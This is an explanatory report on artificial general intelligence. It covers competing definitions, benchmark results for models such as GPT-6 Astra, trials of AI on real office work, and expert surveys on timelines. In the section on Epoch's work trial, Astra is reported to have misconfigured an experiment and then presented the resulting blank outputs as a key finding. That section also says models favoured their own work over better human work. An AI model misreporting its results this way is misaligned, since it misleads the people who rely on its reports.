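# Artificial general intelligence: how near experts think it is, and why its effects are hard to foresee

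## What artificial general intelligence means and how its arrival is forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task. A chess program may outplay every living person and be useless at anything else. A general system could apply knowledge from one field to another and handle problems its builders never prepared it for. Several companies, including OpenAI, have made AGI their stated aim, and researchers, forecasters and investors have tried for years to predict when it will arrive. They do not share a definition, so two people who both expect "AGI by 2030" may have quite different machines in mind.

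Part of the trouble is that breadth of ability and level of ability can vary separately. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text), which were general but barely articulate. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework from researchers at Google DeepMind, grades breadth and performance on separate scales. It defines a "competent" AGI as one that does better than half of skilled adults over a wide range of non-physical tasks.

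### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. By AGI he meant AI systems that match or exceed the human brain's complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can fill almost any industrial or military role that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or modelled on the brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. His definition combines comparison with the human mind and replacement of human work, which later writers split into rival definitions.

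The phrase did not spread from there. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and thought their working title, "Real AI", too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel had two reasons for avoiding "strong AI", the term that the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using: it made existing systems "weak" by implication, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Only some years later did he learn of Gubrud's paper. (Goertzel dates the book to 2005, IBM to 2007.)

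Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* traces the popularity of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to computer scientists who were frustrated with the direction of their field. They expected machines to surpass the human level, but used a separate term, superintelligence, for AI that greatly exceeds the best people at nearly all mental tasks. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told the magazine that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence or are asking whether a machine is conscious. In 2023, he and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGI. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, says today's models are not general because a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less reading.

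Meanwhile the term acquired a legal meaning. In 2019 OpenAI began licensing its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would end once AGI existed, so someone had to decide what counted as AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording changed. A 2023 agreement, revealed by press reports, defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft independent of technical progress, which Willison reads as the end of the clause. One day earlier, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) had restated OpenAI's mission to make AGI benefit everyone, but did not define AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that by September, when OpenAI's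 president Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", he was calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

### Four kinds of definition

Two definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) can both refer to "human level" but measure unrelated things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) therefore sorts definitions by what counts as achieving AGI under each.

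*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of mental skills and the depth of each. It scores ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10%, and a score of 100% is AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice and that a total can hide a crippling gap. For example, a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Aguilera Briones also questions whether these tests, which psychologists validated on people, measure the same property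 in a machine.

OpenAI's Charter, first published in 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is attractive because people outside the field care about work, but it leaves open which occupations count, and how well and at what price the systems must do the work. It also mixes a claim about ability with one about markets. An employer may replace a worker with a cheap machine that can run around the clock, even though its mental abilities fall far short of the worker's, and people do plenty of thinking that nobody pays for. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly object to profit thresholds, pointing out that the iPhone can generate billions without being intelligent.

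Neither list of accomplishments would satisfy Chollet (2019), who argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill is only the output of intelligence. A developer can give an unintelligent system a great deal of skill by supplying enough training or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, after allowing for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks lie from that practice. If two systems have the same starting knowledge and the same practice, on tasks that neither could prepare for, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) applies this idea to AGI, defining it as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve novel problems. The ARC-AGI puzzles are the benchmark for this definition. In the third version, which ARC Prize's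 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes, a system has to explore an environment, model how it works, identify a goal and plan a route to it. Critics object that success may reflect a knack for one family of puzzles.

The remaining approach is to define AGI by a specific test. In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a machine passes if judges who converse with it take it for a person. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should enter an ordinary home and work out how to make coffee. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and would take eight successes as strong evidence of generality. Outsiders can check results like these, unlike a claim that a system can do "most economically valuable work". But developers can aim at a task once it has been named, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds that none of the many proposed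 tests is generally accepted. AGI Society also relays ARC Prize's own warning that near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. This matters now because the leading models in ARC Prize's *Results* score close to 100%.

People can agree on what a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. For example, a company might rent out an AI office worker that drafts contracts, keeps accounts, writes software and answers customers, all without supervision and better than the staff it replaces. Suppose it has no body, forgets each day's events overnight, and can learn a new trade only if its makers retrain it on millions of worked examples. If such jobs made up most of the economy, this system would be AGI under the Charter's wording. It would not be AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because it stores no long-term memories and so cannot reach 100%. Chollet would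 call it highly skilled but not very intelligent, because it needs so much experience to gain each skill. It could win the imitation game but would fail the coffee test, which requires a body.

Aguilera Briones similarly tested a simplified version of the claim that AGI has arrived, which holds that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under a loose definition based on task performance. It did not support the claim under definitions based on psychological profile, skill acquisition or DeepMind's levels, and there was too little evidence about machines replacing workers to judge the claim under the economic definition. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so the exercise illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is.

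### The milestones in order

Forecasters often avoid the term "artificial general intelligence" and instead predict when more precisely defined milestones will arrive. The research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks about full automation of labour, when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Models of automated AI research use the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also use top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

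| Milestone | Ability | Cost | Actual use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI | Human level at most mental tasks | Usually no condition | No condition |
| SAR | Above the best human teams, in AI research only | Implicit in the company's preference | No condition |
| TED-AI | Above top experts at virtually all mental tasks | No condition | No condition |
| Superintelligence | Far above the best people at nearly all mental tasks | No condition | No condition |
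| HLMI | Above human workers at every task | Cheaper than people | No condition |
| Full automation of labour | Above human workers in every occupation | Cheaper than people | No condition: machines *could* do the work |

AGI, TED-AI and superintelligence are increasing levels of ability, and a system that reaches one level has passed those below it. SAR is separate from these levels because it sets a very high standard in a single profession, and it could come before or after AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues say that several strategically important kinds of AI could also come before or after AGI. One is "Recursive AI", which would conduct all AI research and development without human input. They think it could lead to superintelligence, so the higher levels might follow quickly once machines do the research.

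HLMI and full automation of labour usually come last, because they require machines to cost less than human workers and to do every task, including physical ones. A superintelligence that cost more to run than it saved in wages, or that had no robots to direct, would satisfy neither. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 but of full automation only by 2116, even though the two milestones are nearly the same by definition, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Wording alone can apparently shift a forecast by decades.

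### How to read a forecast

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive, and it should spread probability over the possible dates. For example, a forecaster at the end of 2026 might divide 100 points among those dates.

| Arrival | Points | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 5 | 5 |
| 2028 | 12 | 17 |
| 2029 | 10 | 27 |
| 2030 | 8 | 35 |
| 2031 | 6 | 41 |
| 2032 | 5 | 46 |
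| 2033 | 4 | 50 |
| 2034–2050 | 20 | 70 |
| After 2050 | 10 | 80 |
| Never | 20 | 100 |

The forecaster considers 2028 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but she gives only a 17% chance that it will arrive by the end of that year. Her median is 2033, the year by which her cumulative probability reaches 50%. The median is well after the most likely year because she spreads much of the probability over a long range of later dates. A journalist who reports her most likely year instead of her median will make her forecast sound five years earlier.

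Somebody then asks her when the milestone will arrive *if it ever does*. For this conditional forecast, she drops the 20 points on "never" and works with the remaining 80. The running total passes half of that, 40 points, during 2031. The date has moved two years earlier, although she has not changed her mind. Other conditions, such as no major war or no ban on development, would shift it again.

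The median also shifts as time passes. If 2028 ends without the milestone, 83 points are left. Assuming she had spread the 20 points for 2034–2050 evenly, her median is now about 2041, eight years later than before, even though she has learned only that the milestone did not arrive by the end of 2028. A later median is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has changed her view of the technology.

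The median of a group's forecasts is usually the middle answer. If one forecaster's median is 2033 and two colleagues' medians are 2029 and 2060, the group's median is 2033. That figure doesn't show the 31-year gap between the colleagues' medians or how unsure each forecaster is.

### Capability, use and effect

These milestones all concern what machines can do, not when most firms and households will use them or when society will look visibly different. A capability may exist for a while only in one company's data centre. In September 2026, according to AGI Society, OpenAI credited its proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, to an internal model more capable than its newly released GPT-6 Astra. Even after a system is released, buyers have to find it affordable, trust it, fit it into their work and satisfy the law. Hendrycks and colleagues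 say that their score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy, and Altman writes that society and technology "co-evolve", which takes time.

Each question needs its own evidence. Forecasters can judge capability from tests of systems, use from records of what firms and households do with AI, and effects on society from wages, employment, output or other measures. The effects can come before the capability, because people act on what they expect. Musser notes that the idea of AGI has already steered trillions of dollars in investment. A firm that stops hiring graduates because its directors expect AGI in 2030 changes the labour market now, whether or not the directors turn out to be right.

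## Tests of whether present systems already qualify

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within three days two executives had said that AGI existed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing by welcoming people to "the AGI era". According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. On 6 September Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that he tied the achievement to Astra's training on 100,000 Nvidia chips. Huang had declared AGI before, according to TechSpot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted in August that the company would have AGI internally by the end of the year, but outsiders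 could not examine such a system, and his April statement of OpenAI's principles had not defined AGI.

Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society observed a week after the launch. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of such claims, who wrote within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Nobody can check the announcements as they stand, but anyone can look at how Astra and its rivals do on tests that other people proposed.

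### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September AGI Society compared Astra's public results with proposed tests for AGI going back to Turing's imitation game. Astra succeeded most clearly on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games described below, and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level math problems, where OpenAI reports a score of 97.6%.

Astra scored well below the maximum on other benchmarks: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Some of these results are large advances. OpenAI says that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 75 minutes per task, compared with 40 for Astra. None of these benchmarks has a score at which a system counts as AGI, so it would be too strong to say that Astra failed them.

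Some of the older proposed tests had no Astra results. AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain. It says that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions. Wozniak's coffee test would need a robot. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson's employment test would need a trial across the range of jobs that people do for pay, and the closest to that so far are the few work tests discussed later in this section.

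AGI Society also warns against pooling the achievements of different systems. An internal OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Only the formalisation and verification count as evidence on whether Astra is AGI.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize designed the games to require only very basic prior knowledge, and people can solve all of them. Frontier models had scored about 1% before Astra, according to Forrester.

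ARC Prize reports two headline scores for Astra on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes its moves back.

A game can run to hundreds of moves, and the model receives it as a long series of separate requests. Under the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes, and its hidden reasoning is lost between requests. The second harness, the "provider adapter", uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve that reasoning between requests and condense the history when the conversation gets long.

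The rest of ARC Prize's results suggest that most of the missing 37 points came from this loss of memory and not from an inability to understand the games. ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it reasons before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
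| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra solved nearly everything, even at the lowest settings. The run that scored 99.9% was also cheaper, at about $19,000, than the run that scored 62.7%, which cost about $26,000.

ARC Prize now publishes scores from both the standard harness and the adapter. It keeps the standard harness so that every company's model is treated alike, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But the people who set the human baseline could remember their reasoning between moves, so the adapter is arguably closer to how they played.

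ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took, for each level, the median number of actions among those who finished it. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than this on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, even on games that machines could solve. But the measure counts only experience gained inside the game, not the enormous amount of training that came before. Chollet's definition of intelligence is supposed to account for prior practice, and it isn't clear how to do that for a model trained on much of the internet.

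ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of human intelligence. He also said that the "general" in AGI probably means no single test is enough.

### DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI* avoids a single finish line. Its two scales form a grid, with performance down the side and breadth across the top.

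| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | None |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not achieved |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, an image generator | Not achieved |
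| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not achieved |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Not achieved |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question. To rate as "competent" at translation, a system must beat half of the people who can translate, which is a much higher standard than beating half of the public. To earn a level in the "general" column, a system must reach that level's standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system's level depends on what it can do, regardless of how it works inside or whether anybody has deployed it.

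This handles uneven systems well up to a point. Deep Blue, for example, is at level 4 for chess and has no place in the general column. But the 2023 paper did not fix the list of tasks, so it is unclear what "most" tasks means. A grader will place Astra high in the general column if the list is filled with mathematics, coding and examinations, but may not if it is filled with editing, teaching and managing projects. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which adapts the grid, already found it hard to say which stage language models had reached. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), acknowledges that the field lacks empirical grounding and proposes a taxonomy of the human mental abilities an AGI should match. That moves DeepMind closer to the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues.

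### Ten abilities and a percentage

Hendrycks and colleagues use a fixed list of ten abilities, each worth 10 percentage points. They split each ability into narrower ones worth a few points each and describe tasks for testing them, many of which people find easy. In October 2025 they published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
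| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | Sort cards by a rule nobody has stated | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0 | 0 |
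| Retrieving memories | List uses of a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in about two years, but three rows did not change. Hendrycks and colleagues consider the zero for storing memories the most important, and compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. They also describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a user can paste a whole project into the model's working memory at the start of every session, so that the model seems to remember it. This gets expensive, and fails when a job involves weeks of accumulated detail. ARC-AGI-3's provider adapter could be seen as a contortion, since it preserves Astra's reasoning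 during one game but does not give it a lasting memory.

These figures are more than a year old and do not cover Astra or its rivals. A new grading would presumably raise the reasoning score, because Hendrycks and colleagues count the ARC puzzles as a test of reasoning. It is less clear that the memory score would rise, because what Astra learns in a session "dies with the run", according to Forrester.

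Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would fit the engine analogy better, and it would give GPT-5 a total of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total. They specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a model with the best tests available, and two honest graders may reach different totals.

### Ten tasks and a threshold of eight

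Marcus is one of the authors of that definition, but when he answered Huang he pointed to another list. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. In shortened form, the ten tasks are:

1. Watch a new film, follow its twists and answer questions about the characters and their motives.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
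3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-level screenplays on the same terms.
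9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-level scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check.

The public evidence is strongest for the video game and proof tasks. Astra did very well at ARC-AGI-3, and in the newly released strategy game Slay the Spire 2 it won 35% of runs at the hardest setting, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Top human players win about 95%, but the task requires only the basics. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is an impressive instance of the tenth task. A cautious count is therefore two tasks met. Several others look within reach, but "reliably" and "bug-free" are strict requirements. A handful of good legal briefs, for example, would not show that a system never invents a case.

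Three of the tasks call for prize-winning work, so a system that did all the others would score seven, one short of the threshold. To reach eight, it would also have to write a Pulitzer-level book, write an Oscar-level screenplay or make a Nobel-level discovery, and very few people ever do any of these. Forrester objects that several of the requirements look more like superintelligence than AGI, which is a fair objection to these three. A pass would be strong evidence of generality, as Marcus and Brundage intended, but a score of seven would be much weaker evidence about whether a system matches ordinary people.

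### A trial on ordinary work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's jobs. In the October 2026 round, according to Mantell and Stewart, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

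In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders judged the work by the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. The score is the share of those standards that the work met, and 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%. If a person had submitted the work, Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision.

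Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still put so much information in a chart that it was hard to read. Both models were better at coding and data analysis, where the task is clearly defined.

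The November round covered newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models met the contractor standard at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

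This is a small test at one unusual employer, and people who do the jobs chose the tasks and set the standard. The results also reflect a selection effect. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Hong and colleagues say that Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task that AI masters, "no model passed any task" will remain true of the other tasks even as AI takes over more of the work.

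Larger tests of paid work show similarly steep improvement from a low base. In the Remote Labor Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, AI systems attempt freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each result with a paid professional's. When the index began, the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of the 240 projects. Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to The Decoder.

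The choice of tasks can reverse the ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2, which beat it by 17 points at Epoch. GDPx has 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, chosen because Kan and colleagues expect the most capable models to be worth their price there. Results also vary by subject. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 at software.

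### Why near-perfect scores and rejected work coexist

Simple probability explains part of this. Suppose a report must meet 20 requirements, and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 95%, but the chance that a given report meets all 20 is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. At 82% per requirement, the chance falls to about 2%. A model's average score can therefore improve a great deal before its users can stop checking the work, and the model can then become usable quite suddenly.

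Hong and colleagues add that benchmarks differ from jobs in content. Test designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people can do. They also favour questions that are easy to grade, which leaves out much of the judgement in ordinary work. A program can check whether a proof is valid, but no program can detect that Astra's blank results came from its own settings. Developers also sometimes train their models for the test.

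A system that saturates a benchmark can do that kind of task under those conditions, while a rejected report shows that the system cannot yet do that kind of job unsupervised. Whether either result determines if a system is AGI depends on how one defines the term. Blaise Agüera y Arcas counts the first language models as AGI because, he says in Musser, the range of things one could ask of them was open-ended. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, says that it speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark.

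Forrester, a consultancy, deserves credit for writing down its criteria in August 2025, before the models it would judge. It now calls Astra a "competent" AGI because the model builds its own tools, learns within a session and can clarify a goal through conversation. But Forrester's first stage requires only that a system work within a specific domain and under close supervision, which leaves out most of what "general" usually means. DeepMind's level of the same name is much harder to reach.

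In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) concludes that a later model, Fable 5.2, is "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI that equals the majority of human experts in most of the mental work possible on a computer, and acknowledges that this excludes most actual jobs. Fable turned a small keyboard into a games console at the first attempt, without instructions. It also rebuilt the poet W. H. Auden's famously difficult 1941 literature course. Mollick found no major errors in the course, but the first version was joyless, and Fable did not identify the problem until he complained.

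Mollick also told Fable to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and produced a plan that would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had written it. He stopped it before it began trading, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them too little in return, so nobody knows whether it could have run the business. Time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI can complete, partly address this question. A full trial would have taken a year, and a model can be replaced sooner than that. Anthropic had replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 within weeks of Epoch's October test.

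## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed large numbers of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 to estimate when future AI systems might arrive. The 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the 2116 date for full automation of labour both come from its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

### Who answers, and what they see

In 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people to take its survey, everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It received 2,778 replies. Earlier rounds had drawn on only two conferences. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which survey leader Katja Grace wrote to answer critics. Respondents received about $50 each.

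No respondent sees every question. AI Impacts sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of the sample, and often words the same question differently for different groups. Because it assigns the wordings at random, a large difference between two groups' answers can be attributed to the wording rather than to differences between the respondents.

One of these experiments compares two ways of asking when HLMI will arrive. Half of the respondents are given fixed probabilities and asked in how many years the chance of HLMI will be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half are given fixed years and asked for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two formats should agree, since both ask for three points on the same curve. But Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that the 50% point was 17 years away for the fixed-probabilities group and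 34 years away for the fixed-years group. Earlier rounds had shown the same pattern. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The 2047 figure is therefore a compromise between about 2040 and about 2057.

### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts has to estimate each person's full forecast from only three points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) separates the work into two steps, fitting a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, and notes that both require judgement.

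For the first step, AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters. The fitted curve gives the respondent's probability that the milestone will have arrived by any date. The fit is approximate because two parameters usually can't match three answers exactly. A gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, so it can't represent the view that the milestone may never arrive.

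The choice of curve matters most for respondents who expect a long wait. Suppose a respondent gives a milestone a 6% chance within 10 years, 11% within 20 and 25% within 50. To estimate when her probability reaches 50%, an analyst has to extend a curve beyond her answers. A gamma curve that fits them well reaches 50% after roughly 120 years. A lognormal curve, which is also commonly used, fits them about equally well but reaches 50% after roughly 160 years.

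For the second step, AI Impacts takes the mean of the individual curves. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on are the probabilities that n respondents give to arrival by year t, the group's curve is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Taking the median instead can give a different date. Imagine that five respondents give a milestone a 90%, 80%, 60%, 10% and 5% chance of arriving by 2050. The mean is 49%, so the group has not quite reached even odds. The median is 60%, so it passed them some time earlier. Three of the five people think the milestone more likely than not by 2050, and the published date would still fall after 2050.

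The date for full automation depends more on these choices than the date for HLMI does. HLMI in 2047 was 24 years away when researchers answered, within the 50-year range that the fixed-years questions usually cover. Full automation in 2116 was 93 years away, and for people who answered in the fixed-years format, anything that far out depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Those who answered in the other format named a year for 50% themselves. Both dates depend on the choice between mean and median. Adamczewski released his code with the reanalysis, so anyone can run other analyses on the data, according to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

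### How the dates have moved

In 2016, the combined answers gave an even chance of HLMI by 2061. In the 2022 survey, the date was 2060, only one year earlier. (*2022 AI expert survey results* first reported it as 2059, and AI Impacts later corrected its code and data.) In the 2023 survey, it was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in 2022.

The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds is the obvious explanation for the shift toward earlier forecasts. A change in the sample is a less likely explanation. AI Impacts invited authors from four more venues in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. Question format does not explain the shift either, since even the 2023 format that produced the later forecast gave 34 years, compared with the combined 2022 forecast of 37.

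Researchers moved their forecasts for specific tasks much less. The 2022 and 2023 rounds shared 32 questions about tasks such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. On average, the forecast dates moved earlier by only one year, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Part of the difference arises because the same change in the expected speed of progress shifts distant dates by more years. If researchers conclude that progress is a third faster than they had thought, a task six years away moves closer by a year or two, and a milestone 40 years away by ten. Researchers can also picture an AI folding laundry more easily than an AI doing every task, so their forecasts for the latter may follow the general mood more closely.

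The forecast date for full automation of labour moved even further, from 2164 to 2116. Respondents in 2023 gave an earlier date than those in 2016 for a 50% chance of full automation, but a later date for a 10% chance. They were more confident that it would come within a century or so, and thought it less likely to come very soon.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in late 2024, but the results did not appear until autumn 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.hu, reports that half of AI researchers in the survey put the chance of human extinction or loss of power at 10% or more. This may not be a change from 2023, when between 37.8% and 51.4% gave outcomes that bad at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded. The late-2024 answers predate GPT-5 and later models, so they are little evidence of how researchers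 reacted to the models of 2026.

### Why 2047 and 2116 are both in the same survey

Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation, which covers every occupation, should come no later than HLMI, which covers every task. Yet the researchers placed full automation 69 years later. The gap was consistent across surveys, also exceeding 60 years in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, to 1,714 people for HLMI and 774 for full automation, so the gap is unlikely to come from a more sceptical group answering the second question.

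Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but suggest several explanations. Other answers in the survey allow at least a rough test of some of them.

One difference is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents asked about full automation may have been allowing for wars and bans, but the gap seems too large for that to explain all of it. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which implies about 30% by 2037 if the probability rises in a straight line. They gave full automation only 10% by 2037. To explain that difference, disruption would have to prevent two out of every three cases in which machines would otherwise have succeeded by then, and few researchers can have been that pessimistic about the next 14 years.

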